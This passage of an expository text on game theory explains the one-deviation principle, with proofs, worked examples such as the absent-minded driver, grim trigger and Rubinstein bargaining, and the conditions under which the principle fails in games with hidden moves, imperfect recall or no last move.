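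Now suppose the equality holds at all histories of height k or less, and let h be a history of height k + 1. Every history that can come next has height k or less, so following s from there gives the folding-back value. Each action at h therefore has the same value whether we follow s afterward or use the folding-back values. The action s chooses at h is best when s is followed afterward, so it is also best under folding back, and V(s, h) = W(h).

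The textbook leaves the converse as an exercise, and the same induction proves it. If s is folding-back optimal, it chooses a best action at each history h of height 1, which gives W(h). By induction on height, following s after any action gives the folding-back value of the history reached. A single deviation at h therefore gives at most W(h), which s already gives.

**Step 2: a strategy is folding-back optimal if and only if it is sequentially optimal.** The main task is to show that no strategy t can give more than W(h) from any history h. At height 1 this is true because W(h) is the highest value of any action. Suppose it is true up to height k, let h have height k + 1, and let a be the action that t chooses there. Then

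W(h) ≥ W(h, a) ≥ V(t, h).

The first inequality holds because W(h) is a maximum. For the second, W(h, a) is an average of the W values at the next histories, and V(t, h) is the average of the payoffs from t at the same histories with the same weights. The inequality holds because, by assumption, t gives no more than W at any of these histories. So no strategy gives more than W(h). By Step 1, a folding-back optimal strategy gives exactly W(h), so it is sequentially optimal. Conversely, a sequentially optimal strategy is one-step optimal, so by Step 1 it is folding-back optimal.

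The induction explains why the single-deviation test detects any strategy that is not optimal at every history. Suppose following s gives less than the folding-back value W at some histories, and let h be one with the smallest height. At all later histories s gives W, so the test values every action at h correctly and finds a better action than the one s prescribes. For (R; y; v), h is (L, a).

All one-step optimal strategies therefore also have the same value, W(h), at every history h, however the player breaks ties. The proof by contradiction does not establish this or produce an optimal strategy, but it does not need a best action to exist. The induction given here does need one, although Battigalli notes that a version with least upper bounds in place of maxima covers games with infinitely many actions and a fixed maximum length.

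### Checking the branching game in five comparisons

The backward induction solution of the branching game was (R; x; v) for Ann and (b; c) for Bob. Verifying that it is a subgame perfect equilibrium takes one comparison at each of the five decisions.

| History | Player | Payoff from the prescribed choice | Payoff from the single deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L, a) | Ann | x: 4 | y: 1 |
| (R, c) | Ann | v: 3 | w: 0 |
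| L | Bob | b: 2 | a, followed by x: 1 |
| R | Bob | c, followed by v: 2 | d: 1 |
| Null history | Ann | R, followed by c and v: 3 | L, followed by b: 2 |

The prescribed choice is better in every row, so the combination is a subgame perfect equilibrium. The later choices in each row come from the proposed strategies, so the comparisons can be made in any order. The order matters only when the player changes the strategy as she goes.

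Without the principle, one would have to compare complete strategies in every subgame. At the null history, Ann has seven alternative strategies and Bob has three. Ann and Bob each have one alternative in the subgame at L and one in the subgame at R. Ann also has one alternative at (L, a) and one at (R, c). This makes 16 comparisons instead of five.

Checking only single deviations reduces the work more as the game gets longer, and the reduction grows quickly. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* considers 16 decisions with two options each, which allow 65,536 combinations of choices and so 65,535 apparent deviations. There are only 16 single deviations to check. The figure of 65,535 is correct if one player makes all the decisions. If two players make eight each, each has 255 alternative strategies, and there are still 16 checks in total. Simultaneous moves make the reduction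 larger. If two players choose between two actions in each of three stages and observe every earlier choice, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories at which they move. Each player has 2^21 = 2,097,152 strategies but only 21 single deviations to check.

An example in *Sequential Games* shows how the checks work when a player is uncertain about a simultaneous move. Bob first decides whether to burn 2 units of his own payoff while Ann watches. Then they simultaneously choose between two activities. Bob gets 4 if they both choose his favorite, 1 if they both choose hers, and 0 if they choose differently, minus the 2 units if he burned them. He expects Ann to choose her own favorite with probability 3/4 if he burns nothing and 1/4 if he burns the 2 units.

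- If he has burned nothing, his favorite gives him 4 × 1/4 = 1 and hers gives him 3/4.
- If he has burned 2, his favorite gives him 4 × 3/4 − 2 = 1 and hers gives him 1/4 − 2 = −1.75.
- At the start, burning and not burning are both worth 1, provided that he then chooses his favorite.

Two of his eight strategies pass all three checks. In both he chooses his favorite whatever happens, and they differ only in whether he burns the 2 units. If he plans not to burn them but would choose Ann's favorite after burning, he still expects 1 at the start, the highest payoff available. But this plan fails the check at the history after burning, where deviating to his own favorite gains him 2.75.

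### From dynamic programming to perfect equilibrium

Ray credits the principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, the study of how one decision maker should choose actions over time. Blackwell's earlier paper, *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), considers a person who receives income every day, values a unit of income n days ahead at β^n for some discount factor β, and wants a policy that maximizes total expected income. Blackwell credits Ronald Howard with solving the problem for β below 1.

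Howard's policy improvement method is closely related to the single-deviation test. It starts with any policy and looks for decisions that would raise expected income if used once before returning to the old policy. It adopts those decisions and repeats the search until it finds none. Stopping there is justified only if a policy that no such change improves is optimal, which is the one-deviation principle for a problem without a last day. The idea was therefore in use before 1965. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, observes that Blackwell's theorems easily prove another assumption behind the method, that with discounting an optimal policy can repeat the same decision rule forever.

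In game theory, the one-deviation principle grew out of the question of what players should do at histories an equilibrium does not reach. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger trace the backward induction algorithm to Kuhn's work of 1953 and subgame perfect equilibrium to Selten's of 1965. They regard the equivalence of the two in finite games as essentially a one-deviation principle, because the algorithm checks each player's choices one at a time while subgame perfection considers every change a player could make.

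In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten explains that he introduced perfect equilibrium to exclude strategies that prescribe disequilibrium behavior in unreached subgames. He concludes that the original definition does not remove every difficulty of this kind, so he renames it "subgame perfect" and reserves "perfect" for a stricter concept. He also points out that the normal form, the table of payoffs for all combinations of complete strategies, does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect. In the branching game, Ann's strategies (R; x; v) and (R; y; v) give both players the same payoffs against each of Bob's strategies. Their rows in the table are therefore identical, although only one of the two strategies belongs to the subgame perfect equilibrium.

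Selten proposes the agent normal form instead, which treats each of a player's decisions as if a separate agent with the player's payoffs made it. Each agent can change only one choice, so in an equilibrium among the agents no single deviation is profitable when valued from the start of the game. The example with probability 0.8 shows that this is not enough. If three agents make Ann's choices R, y and v, none of them can raise the payoff of 3 by acting alone. The agent at (L, a) gains nothing by giving up y, because the first agent's choice of R keeps play from reaching that history. Selten's stricter concept deals with such cases by supposing that every agent makes mistakes with some small probability, so that play can reach every history.

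Game theorists now use the principle routinely. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth called the version for subgame perfect equilibrium "well-known" in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, where they extended it to equilibrium concepts for games with hidden moves.

### One-step optimality as rational planning

The usual presentation treats sequential optimality as the standard and single deviations as a convenient way to check it. Battigalli considers step-by-step optimality more basic and calls it a kind of "intra-personal equilibrium", in which the player takes her own later choices as given. This resembles an equilibrium among Selten's agents, except that each agent evaluates its choice from the history where it acts.

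On this reading, the first step of the induction connects two descriptions of the same kind of planning. The second establishes the substantive result that a player who plans this way does as well as she could with any complete plan. That result depends on her preferences staying consistent over time.

Otherwise, a plan can pass every single-deviation test without being sequentially optimal. Suppose the player from the previous section, who ranks prospects by their average minus twice the standard deviation, can also stop at k and take 1.75. She knows that she would take 3 rather than 2 at h, which makes continuing worth only 1.5 to her at k, so she stops. Her plan to stop at k and take 3 at h passes both single-deviation tests. It is not sequentially optimal, because continuing with the plan to take 2 at h would be worth 2 to her at k. No sequentially optimal plan exists, since a plan must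 take 2 at h to be best at k but 3 to be best at h.

Both proofs fail at the same step. Undoing the change at h, which replaces 2 with 3, lowers the value at k from 2 to 1.5. With expected utility, a loss at k would imply that 2 is better than 3 at h, but here she prefers 3 when she reaches h.

A rational player would not keep to a plan to take 2, because at h nothing forces her to and she would rather have 3. If she could bind herself at k, for example with a contract that costs her more than 1 if she takes 3, that would be a further option in the game, and folding back would lead her to sign the contract.

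## Hidden moves, shifting beliefs and imperfect recall

So far, every player has seen all earlier moves before choosing. Card players, bidders and rival firms often act without knowing what others have already done. One-deviation arguments can still work for them, but only if a player's beliefs at one decision fit her beliefs at the next. The arguments can also fail when players forget, or when their preferences are not consistent over time.

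### Information sets and assessments

An information set is a set of histories that the player who moves cannot tell apart. She has the same actions available at each of them, so her strategy specifies one choice for the whole set.

Suppose Ann can stay out and get 2, or enter. If she enters, Bob secretly chooses C or M, and then Ann chooses C or M. She gets 3 if both choose C, 1 if both choose M, and 0 if their choices differ. When she chooses, her information set contains two histories, (Enter, C) and (Enter, M), where the letter is Bob's choice. The game would be the same for her if they chose simultaneously, because she wouldn't know his choice then either. Her payoffs are the same as in the earlier textbook game where a player can stop or continue.

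The standard theory assumes perfect recall, which means that players remember what they knew and did. Battigalli and colleagues state this as two conditions. First, a player never reaches the same information set twice in one play of the game. Second, if two histories belong to the same information set, the player passed through the same earlier information sets and made the same choices there in both histories.

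David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) proposed describing a solution to such a game by an assessment, which consists of a strategy, possibly random, for each player and a system of beliefs. The system of beliefs gives, for each information set, the probability of each history in it. Bonanno (2010) explains in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* that the beliefs describe what a player thinks has happened, while the strategies describe what she expects at the start and what she expects to happen next.

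A player's expected payoff at an information set is the average of her expected payoffs from its histories, weighted by her beliefs. *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) defines an assessment as sequentially rational if no player can raise this payoff at any of her information sets by changing her strategy there "and possibly at information sets of hers that follow". In the single-deviation test, she changes only her choice at that information set.

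### A belief that changes when Ann enters

Suppose Ann gives Bob's choice of C probability 0.8 at the start, but would give it only 0.2 after entering. Her four plans have these expected payoffs:

| Ann's plan | At the start | After entering |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, choose M if she enters | 2 | 0.8 |
| Stay out, choose C if she enters | 2 | 0.6 |
| Enter, choose M | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Enter, choose C | 2.4 | 0.6 |

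The plan in the first row has no profitable single deviation. At the start, changing only the first move lowers her payoff from 2 to 0.2. After entering, changing M to C lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. But changing both moves, so that she enters and chooses C, raises her payoff at the start from 2 to 2.4, so the plan is not sequentially optimal. No plan is sequentially optimal, because only the plan in the last row is best at the start, and it chooses C, which is not best after entry.

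The same failure can occur in an assessment. Suppose Bob's payoff is the same whatever happens, so every strategy is optimal for him, and he chooses C with probability 0.8. Ann's strategy is to stay out and choose M, and her belief in (Enter, C) is 0.2. The assessment passes every single-deviation test, but its strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium, because Ann could get 2.4 by entering and choosing C.

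Ann's belief does not violate Bayes' rule at any information set that play reaches, because she stays out. Weak sequential equilibrium, a widely used solution concept, applies Bayes' rule only at those information sets. It still excludes this assessment, because it requires sequential rationality against all changes of strategy. If the definition used the single-deviation test instead, it would wrongly include the assessment.

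### Where the proof needs Bayes' rule

The finite proof starts from a better strategy and undoes its changes, beginning with the last. Let t be a strategy that does better than the candidate from the player's information set k onward. Let I be a later information set of hers where t makes its last change, and let t′ be the strategy that restores the candidate's choice there. If P(x) is the probability of getting from k to a history x in I when she follows t, then

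V(t, k) − V(t′, k) = the sum, over all x in I, of P(x) × [V(t, x) − V(t′, x)].

The single-deviation test at I weights the same differences by her beliefs at I instead. If her belief in each x is P(x)/P(I), where P(I) is the total probability of reaching I, the sum weighted by P(x) equals P(I) times the gain from the deviation at I, and the proof continues as it did without hidden moves.

In Ann's case, k is the start, t is to enter and choose C, and t′ is to enter and choose M. At the start, replacing M with C raises the value of entering from 0.2 to 2.4. The test after entry uses the other weights, under which the same change loses 0.2, so it gives no reason to choose C.

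Perfect recall also means that the player has made the same choices on the way to every history in I, so the probabilities of her own moves cancel out in P(x)/P(I). The ratio depends only on the other players and on chance, so it is the same for each of her strategies that can lead to I. She can therefore hold one belief at I for all her plans.

Hendon and colleagues proved that a condition of this kind, which they call pre-consistency, is sufficient for the one-deviation principle. It requires a player to derive her later beliefs from her earlier ones by Bayes' rule, even at later information sets that her own strategy avoids. Perea's *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* weakens pre-consistency to updating consistency, which keeps only the part that the proof uses. Perea shows that updating consistency is necessary and sufficient for the principle to hold for every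 assignment of payoffs to the terminal histories.

It is necessary because, if the player's belief at I differs from the one that Bayes' rule would give her starting from k, some bet on the histories in I has a negative expected payoff under her actual belief and a positive one under the updated belief. Suppose she chooses at k between a small safe payoff and going to I, where she can take the bet or decline it and get nothing. If she plans to take the safe payoff and decline the bet, changing either choice alone is not profitable, but changing both is if the safe payoff is small enough. Ann's game has this structure, with C in place of the bet.

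Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) gives a condition, minimal consistency, that is slightly stronger than updating consistency and easy to apply. It requires that when a player moves from one of her information sets to the next, she keeps her plan for decisions she has yet to reach. She must also update her beliefs about the others by conditional probability whenever the strategies she believes they are using could lead to the next information set with positive probability. This holds even if her own strategy rules out reaching that set, so Ann's intention to stay out doesn't justify the switch from 0.8 to 0.2. Watson proves that the one-deviation principle then holds in every finite game with perfect recall. The proof undoes all the changes at the last stage together. It applies minimal consistency repeatedly along the path from the earlier information set to show that the beliefs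 there imply the beliefs used in the last-stage tests.

### What a player's own move can tell her

Ann's entry gives her no information about Bob, because all his strategies are compatible with it. If her beliefs concern only Bob's strategies, she conditions on the same event before and after entry, so by the chain rule her belief in C must stay at 0.8.

In Battigalli and De Vito's model, a player also has beliefs about her own behavior, and these beliefs are her plan. If Ann plans to stay out, she gives entry probability zero, so the chain rule allows her any new belief once she has entered, including 0.2 for C. Battigalli and De Vito therefore add an independence condition, which requires that a player's beliefs about the others not depend on what she does. Under this condition Ann's belief in C stays at 0.8 after she enters, so she plans C there, and folding back then gives entry as her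 best choice.

Some beliefs can depend harmlessly on a player's own move. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe simultaneously chooses Quit or Continue. She is certain that he will quit. If he continues, she sees this and moves again. Forward consistency only requires her to update her beliefs whenever she can, so she may expect different things from Joe after (Left, Continue) and (Right, Continue), even though he made the same move. Standard consistency requires her to hold the same belief about him in both cases.

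The difference cannot cause a profitable change of plan to be missed. At the start, Isa gives both histories probability zero whatever she does, so her choices there cannot affect her initial expected payoff. Neither history precedes the other, so her choice at one cannot affect her expected payoff at the other. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the two kinds of belief also give equivalent predictions about which strategies rational players might use if they reason about one another's rationality.

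Kreps and Wilson's requirement is much stricter. They call an assessment consistent if it is the limit of assessments in which every action has positive probability and all beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. In Ann's game, suppose she enters with probability 1/m and Bob chooses C with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives (Enter, C) probability 0.8 for every m, so the limit is also 0.8. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. Watson shows that consistency implies minimal consistency, so single-deviation tests are valid for sequential equilibria.

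Conditions that make the tests valid can still allow odd beliefs. In one of Watson's examples, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who does not know the state chooses an experiment whose result a receiver will see. The receiver can play safe, for a payoff of 0, or act, for a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants the receiver to act. The sender's best experiment reports 1 whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0. After a report of 1, the receiver gives state 1 probability 2/3, is indifferent, and acts.

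The receiver therefore acts with probability 3/4. But in another equilibrium the sender chooses an experiment that reveals the state exactly, and the receiver acts with probability only 1/2. This equilibrium survives because, if the sender chose any other experiment and it reported 1, the receiver would become certain that the state is 0. The receiver would be treating the sender's choice as evidence about the state, which the sender never observed.

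Minimal consistency allows this belief because the receiver had assigned probability zero to the sender's deviation. The single-deviation tests are still correct given the belief. Watson's stronger condition, plain consistency, rules the belief out. It requires that if a player initially regards two parts of the situation as independent, a surprise about one does not change her beliefs about the other unless some information connects them.

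### When players forget

Without perfect recall, a strategy can pass every single-deviation test without being optimal, even if beliefs obey Bayes' rule. Suppose a player chooses A or B, forgets which she chose, and then chooses A or B again. She gets 3 if she chooses A both times, 1 if she chooses B both times, and 0 otherwise. If she plans to choose B twice, Bayes' rule makes her certain at the second decision that she chose B at the first, so switching to A would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. Changing only the first choice would also give her 0. Her plan therefore passes both tests, although choosing A twice would give her 3.

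The proof breaks down because her own choices no longer cancel out of her beliefs. To compare choosing A twice with choosing A and then B, she would have to evaluate the second choice at a history where she had chosen A, but the one-deviation test has her evaluate it under the belief that she chose B. She is in effect two players in a coordination game, one making each choice.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a harder case, the absent-minded driver, in 1997. A driver's route has two intersections that look the same, and at the second the driver does not remember passing the first. Exiting at the first gives a payoff of 0, exiting at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The two intersections are histories in the same information set, although one precedes the other.

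The driver gets 0 by always leaving and 1 by never leaving. Continuing with probability p at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

Suppose the driver adopts this strategy and then reaches an intersection. Under the strategy, the driver reaches the second intersection two out of every three times he reaches the first, so it seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. The driver now considers continuing with some other probability q. There are two ways to evaluate this change.

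If the driver continues with probability q at this intersection and returns to 2/3 at any later one, continuing at the first intersection gives an expected payoff of 2. The overall expected payoff is 3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 for every q, so continuing with probability 2/3 passes the single-deviation test. If the driver uses q both here and at any later intersection, the expected payoff is 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q². This reaches its maximum of 1.8 at q = 1/3, so the change appears profitable. But using 1/3 from the beginning of the trip gives only 1, compared with 4/3 from using 2/3.

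In games with perfect recall and consistent beliefs, if a strategy passes the single-deviation test, no change to the whole continuation can improve on it. In the absent-minded driver's problem, such a change appears to improve on the strategy, but it is a mistake when judged from the start. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry responded that the driver controls only the choice at the present intersection and must take the choice at the other one as given. On that view the single-deviation test is the right one, and the driver has no reason to abandon the original strategy. Their response gives up the usual claim that a player at an information set can revise everything that follows.

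### When preferences are not consistent over time

The earlier example of a player who disliked variation in her payoff showed that the principle can fail without any error in beliefs. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, can also make it fail in this way.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ann can take a payoff of 3 or have someone draw a ball. If the ball is yellow, she gets 6. Otherwise, she learns only that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, winning 6 if she is right. She values each plan by its lowest expected payoff over all possible contents of the urn, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility.

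At the start, drawing and then betting on black is worth 4, because she wins with any of the 60 black or yellow balls. Drawing and then betting on red is worth 2, since there might be no yellow balls. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, she uses Bayes' rule to update the color probabilities for each possible urn. Red is then worth at least 2, because at least one third of the remaining balls are red. Black might be worth 0, because there might be no black balls.

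Her plan to take 3, and to bet on red if she ever has to bet, passes both single-deviation tests. Drawing without changing the bet would give her 2, and changing the bet once she has to make it would reduce her payoff from 2 to 0. But changing both would give her 4. The worst urn for a bet on black changes during the game, because extra yellow balls offset a shortage of black ones at the start but not once she knows the ball is not yellow.

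Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) showed how to avoid such reversals under the maxmin rule. Their condition, rectangularity, requires the set of probabilities to include every combination of a first-stage probability from one model with the later probabilities from another. Ann would have to combine an urn without yellow balls with an urn without black ones, and so allow for an urn with only red balls. Drawing and betting on black would then be worth 0 to her at the start, and taking 3 would be optimal. Her choices would be consistent, but only because she ignored her knowledge that just 30 balls are red.

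Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, study another rule, which averages over the possible probability models instead of taking the worst. They identify when a player who follows this rule can both stick to her plans and base each choice only on what can still happen. Their condition is similar to rectangularity.

### Local checks in recent work on computing equilibria

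Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, call a strategy that passes the single-deviation test a local best response. They find that the difference between local and full best responses does not matter for sequential equilibrium but does matter for perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium, two stricter concepts that suppose players make mistakes with small probabilities.

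Suppose a player can take 1 now, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. If she thinks there is a small chance she will choose 0 by mistake, she should take 1 now. Perfect equilibrium uses local best responses, which account for this risk. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, she plans her whole continuation and allows only for the other players' mistakes, so waiting is just as good.

Local conditions are also easier to compute with. A player's expected payoff contains products of the probabilities she chooses at successive information sets, so it is hard to maximize over all of them at once. With everything else fixed, the payoff is linear in her probabilities at a single information set.

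Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, use this to replace Kreps and Wilson's definition, which requires a suitable sequence of strategies but gives no way to find one. They define approximate equilibria by local conditions at each information set and obtain sequential equilibria as limits when first ε and then γ go to zero. A system of polynomial conditions is necessary and sufficient for an approximate equilibrium. They use this system to find all sequential equilibria of small games by hand. In larger games, they compute one numerically by following a smooth path of solutions.

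Cao and Dang's companion paper, *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* (2025), treats a concept that requires only weak sequential optimality. Local tests cannot just ignore the information sets that a strategy rules out, because a bad choice there can make a better first move look unprofitable, as y did in the branching game. The paper therefore adds a second strategy profile to the local conditions, which allows a direct proof that such an equilibrium exists. Philip Reny's original 1992 proof relied on a stricter equilibrium concept.

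Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapt counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays a game repeatedly and shifts probability at each information set towards actions that would have done better. Their version does this for a given system of beliefs, while keeping the beliefs consistent with the strategies. They prove that it converges to a sequentially rational solution in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In experiments, it also performs well on two classes of games that are not zero-sum.

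Konicki and colleagues use Bonanno's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which one plausibility ranking of histories must account for which actions have positive probability and which histories players consider possible. Bonanno also requires the probabilities to agree with Bayes' rule throughout the game, but Konicki and colleagues spell out this requirement only for information sets that the strategies reach. Their weaker version does not exclude Ann's switch from 0.8 to 0.2. A plausibility ranking can account for her beliefs because she considers both of Bob's moves possible before and after entry, and she never reaches the information set where the probabilities disagree. Her plan to stay out and choose M fails their definition of sequential rationality, which compares whole strategies, but it would pass a test of one choice at a time.

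## Games without a last move

Some games have no fixed end. Two firms can set prices every month as long as both exist, and two bargainers can keep rejecting each other's offers. When play can go on forever, both proofs of the one-deviation principle lose their starting point. The first proof takes a better strategy and undoes its last change, but a strategy that differs from the candidate at infinitely many histories may have no last change. The second works upward from histories of height 1, but a history from which play can go on forever has no finite height. Folding back also has no final decision to start from, so Battigalli defines rational planning in general as one-step optimality, which does not refer to a last stage.

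### A reward for never stopping

The one-deviation principle can fail in games without a last move. Suppose a single player chooses in every period whether to stop or continue. Stopping in any period ends the game with a payoff of 0, and never stopping gives her a payoff of 1.

She plans to stop at every history. If she changes one choice, she continues for one period, stops in the next and still gets 0. Changing a thousand choices also gives her 0. No single deviation therefore improves on the plan, but continuing forever would give her 1 from any history. She gains only by changing infinitely many choices.

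The tests in this example all end in ties, but the same failure can occur without ties. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe a game in which player 1 can stop play in odd periods and player 2 in even ones. Both get −1/t if play stops in an odd period t, 1/t if it stops in an even period t, and 1 if it never stops. Player 1's strategy is always to continue, and player 2's is always to stop. In period 1, continuing gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 and stopping gives −1. In period 2, stopping gives player 2 a payoff of 1/2, while continuing once and stopping in period 4 gives 1/4. The same pattern holds in every later period, so each single deviation makes the deviator strictly worse off. But since player 1 always continues, player 2 could get 1 by always continuing too, so the two strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium.

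### Continuity at infinity

The usual remedy is to assume that the distant future matters little. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls a game continuous at infinity if, for every player i,

sup |uᵢ(z) − uᵢ(z′)| → 0 as t → ∞,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) covers all pairs of complete plays z and z′ that agree in the first t periods. The never-stopping game violates this condition. Stopping in period t + 1 and never stopping agree for t periods, yet their payoffs differ by 1 however large t is.

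Discounting usually guarantees the condition. If players discount payoffs by a factor δ below 1 per period, and the payoffs in any one period differ by at most M, then the total payoffs of two plays that agree for the first t periods differ by at most Mδᵗ/(1 − δ), which shrinks to zero as t grows.

Manea proves that continuity at infinity is enough by reducing the problem to finitely many periods. Let s be one-step optimal, and suppose that from some history h another strategy r gives the player a positive amount G more than s.

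1. Choose a period T so late that two plays which agree through T differ in payoff by less than G/2. Let r′ follow r through period T and s afterward. It gives up less than half of the gain, so it still does better than s from h.
2. Undo the remaining changes as in the finite proof, but one whole period at a time, from period T back to h. Since s is one-step optimal, no step lowers the payoff from h, but the last one leaves s itself, which contradicts the fact that r′ did better.

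The proof restores a whole period at a time because r′ may differ from s at infinitely many histories, though only in finitely many periods. For example, if a player can choose any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible histories in the next period.

The discount factor determines how late the cut must be. If δ = 0.9 and payoffs within a period differ by at most 5, the differences after the first 44 periods add up to less than 0.5 after discounting. A deviation that gains 1 in total is therefore still profitable if the player returns to her original strategy after 44 periods.

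With discounting, the one-deviation test also works in the never-stopping example if the reward arrives gradually. Suppose the player receives 1 − δ in each period she continues. Never stopping is still worth 1, but stopping after t periods is now worth 1 − δᵗ. Continuing once raises her payoff from 0 to 1 − δ, so the plan to stop at every history fails the test.

A backward argument can also start from a distant period. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) solves everything beyond a sufficiently distant period at once, then works back through the finitely many periods before it. The paper calls this "backward induction from infinity".

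### Grim trigger and other infinite plans

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously cooperate or defect. Here each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

If the players repeat the game a known number of times, they defect in every round. As *Refundable Deposits* (2026) explains, nobody can punish a final-round defection, so both defect there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. In an infinitely repeated game, the players can always punish a defection in a later round.

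A player following grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. We need only two checks to find out whether it is an equilibrium for both players to follow it, because every history either contains a defection or does not.

If no one has defected, following grim trigger gives a player 3 in every period, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). If she deviates once, she gets 5 now. She then returns to grim trigger, which prescribes defection because she has defected, and gets 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The deviation gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later period, so it is unprofitable if 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

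Once someone has defected, both players defect forever. A player who cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 in that period and does not change later play, so the deviation loses 1 for any discount factor.

| Discount factor | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting once | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | no |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | yes |

Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 1/2. The game is continuous at infinity, so these checks also rule out any gain from more elaborate plans, such as defecting in every third period.

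The same method works for a less obvious equilibrium, one of Manea's examples, in which the players take turns defecting against each other. Suppose any departure from the rotation leads to permanent defection. With the payoffs used here, a player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 in every second period starting with the next, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). Defecting would give her 1 in every period, or 1/(1 − δ). She keeps to the rotation if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. The player whose turn it is to defect would lose by cooperating, whatever the discount factor. Rotation can therefore be an equilibrium at δ = 0.3, where grim trigger fails, although the players' payoffs add up to only 5 per round instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

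Bargaining adds infinitely many possible actions. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit until one accepts the other's proposal, and each discounts payoffs by a factor of δ per period. Suppose the proposer always keeps 1/(1 + δ) and offers δ/(1 + δ), and the responder accepts that offer or anything better. With δ = 0.9, the shares are about 0.526 and 0.474. A responder who rejects will propose in the next period and receive 1/(1 + δ), which is worth δ/(1 + δ) today, the same as the offer. A proposer who offers less is rejected and receives δ/(1 + δ) one period later, which is worth δ²/(1 + δ) today, less than the 1/(1 + δ) from the original proposal. Offering more gives away part of the unit for no gain. No single deviation is profitable, so the strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Manea shows that the equilibrium is essentially unique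 with a separate argument that repeatedly eliminates dominated offers and replies.

### Payoffs that can drop but not jump up

Manea's proof requires the shortened deviation to be nearly as good as the original, or better. The proof therefore still works if payoffs drop suddenly when play goes on forever, as long as they do not jump up.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger state the condition in terms of preferences. A player's preferences are lower semi-continuous if, whenever she prefers one play to another, she also prefers every play sufficiently close to the first over the second. Suppose an infinite deviation produces a play she prefers to the one her strategy gives. Then at some history along that play, every continuation is better for her than the play her strategy gives. She can follow the deviation to that history and then return to her strategy. This deviation is profitable and makes only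 finitely many changes, so the finite argument rules it out. The proof does not depend on the size of the gain, so it does not need numerical payoffs. It does assume perfect information and no chance moves.

The one-deviation principle can hold even when a game is not continuous at infinity. One example is the never-stopping game with its rewards reversed, so that stopping at any time gives 1 and never stopping gives 0. A plan that never stops from some history onward fails the one-deviation test there, because stopping immediately gives 1 instead of 0. Every other plan gives 1 from every history and is therefore optimal.

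Lower semi-continuity does not guarantee that an optimal plan exists. If stopping in period t pays 1 − 1/t and never stopping pays 0, preferences are lower semi-continuous, but the player can always do better by stopping later. No plan is sequentially optimal, and none passes every single-deviation test.

In 1984, Charles Blair identified lower semi-continuity as the relevant requirement for a single decision maker. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger extend this result to many players and to other definitions of which plays are close. They also show that if players have finitely many options at every move, continuity at infinity is equivalent to full continuity under one particular definition of closeness, and so stronger than the principle needs.

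Continuity is unnecessary if each player moves only finitely often along every play, since every deviation then has a last change on the path it produces. Suppose a different person makes each decision in the game where play stops in odd or even periods, with the same payoffs as before. The strategies in which odd movers continue and even movers stop then form a subgame perfect equilibrium, because the infinite deviation would require infinitely many people to act together.

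Battigalli proves the principle for compact-continuous games and any fixed conjecture, including a probabilistic one. In these games, the set of complete plays is compact and payoffs are continuous, using a distance between plays that gives less weight to differences in later actions. Compactness means, roughly, that if a sequence of possible plays approaches a limit, that limit is also a possible play. The proof approximates the infinite game by a long finite one. A strategy that is not sequentially optimal in the original game fails a single-deviation test in a good enough approximation, and then in the original game as well.

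Battigalli's definition applies these conditions separately to plays of each length. Read literally, it would include the never-stopping game, which has only one play of each length and so cannot violate continuity. The definition must also compare plays of different lengths, for instance by adding a dummy move in every period after a play ends, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger do.

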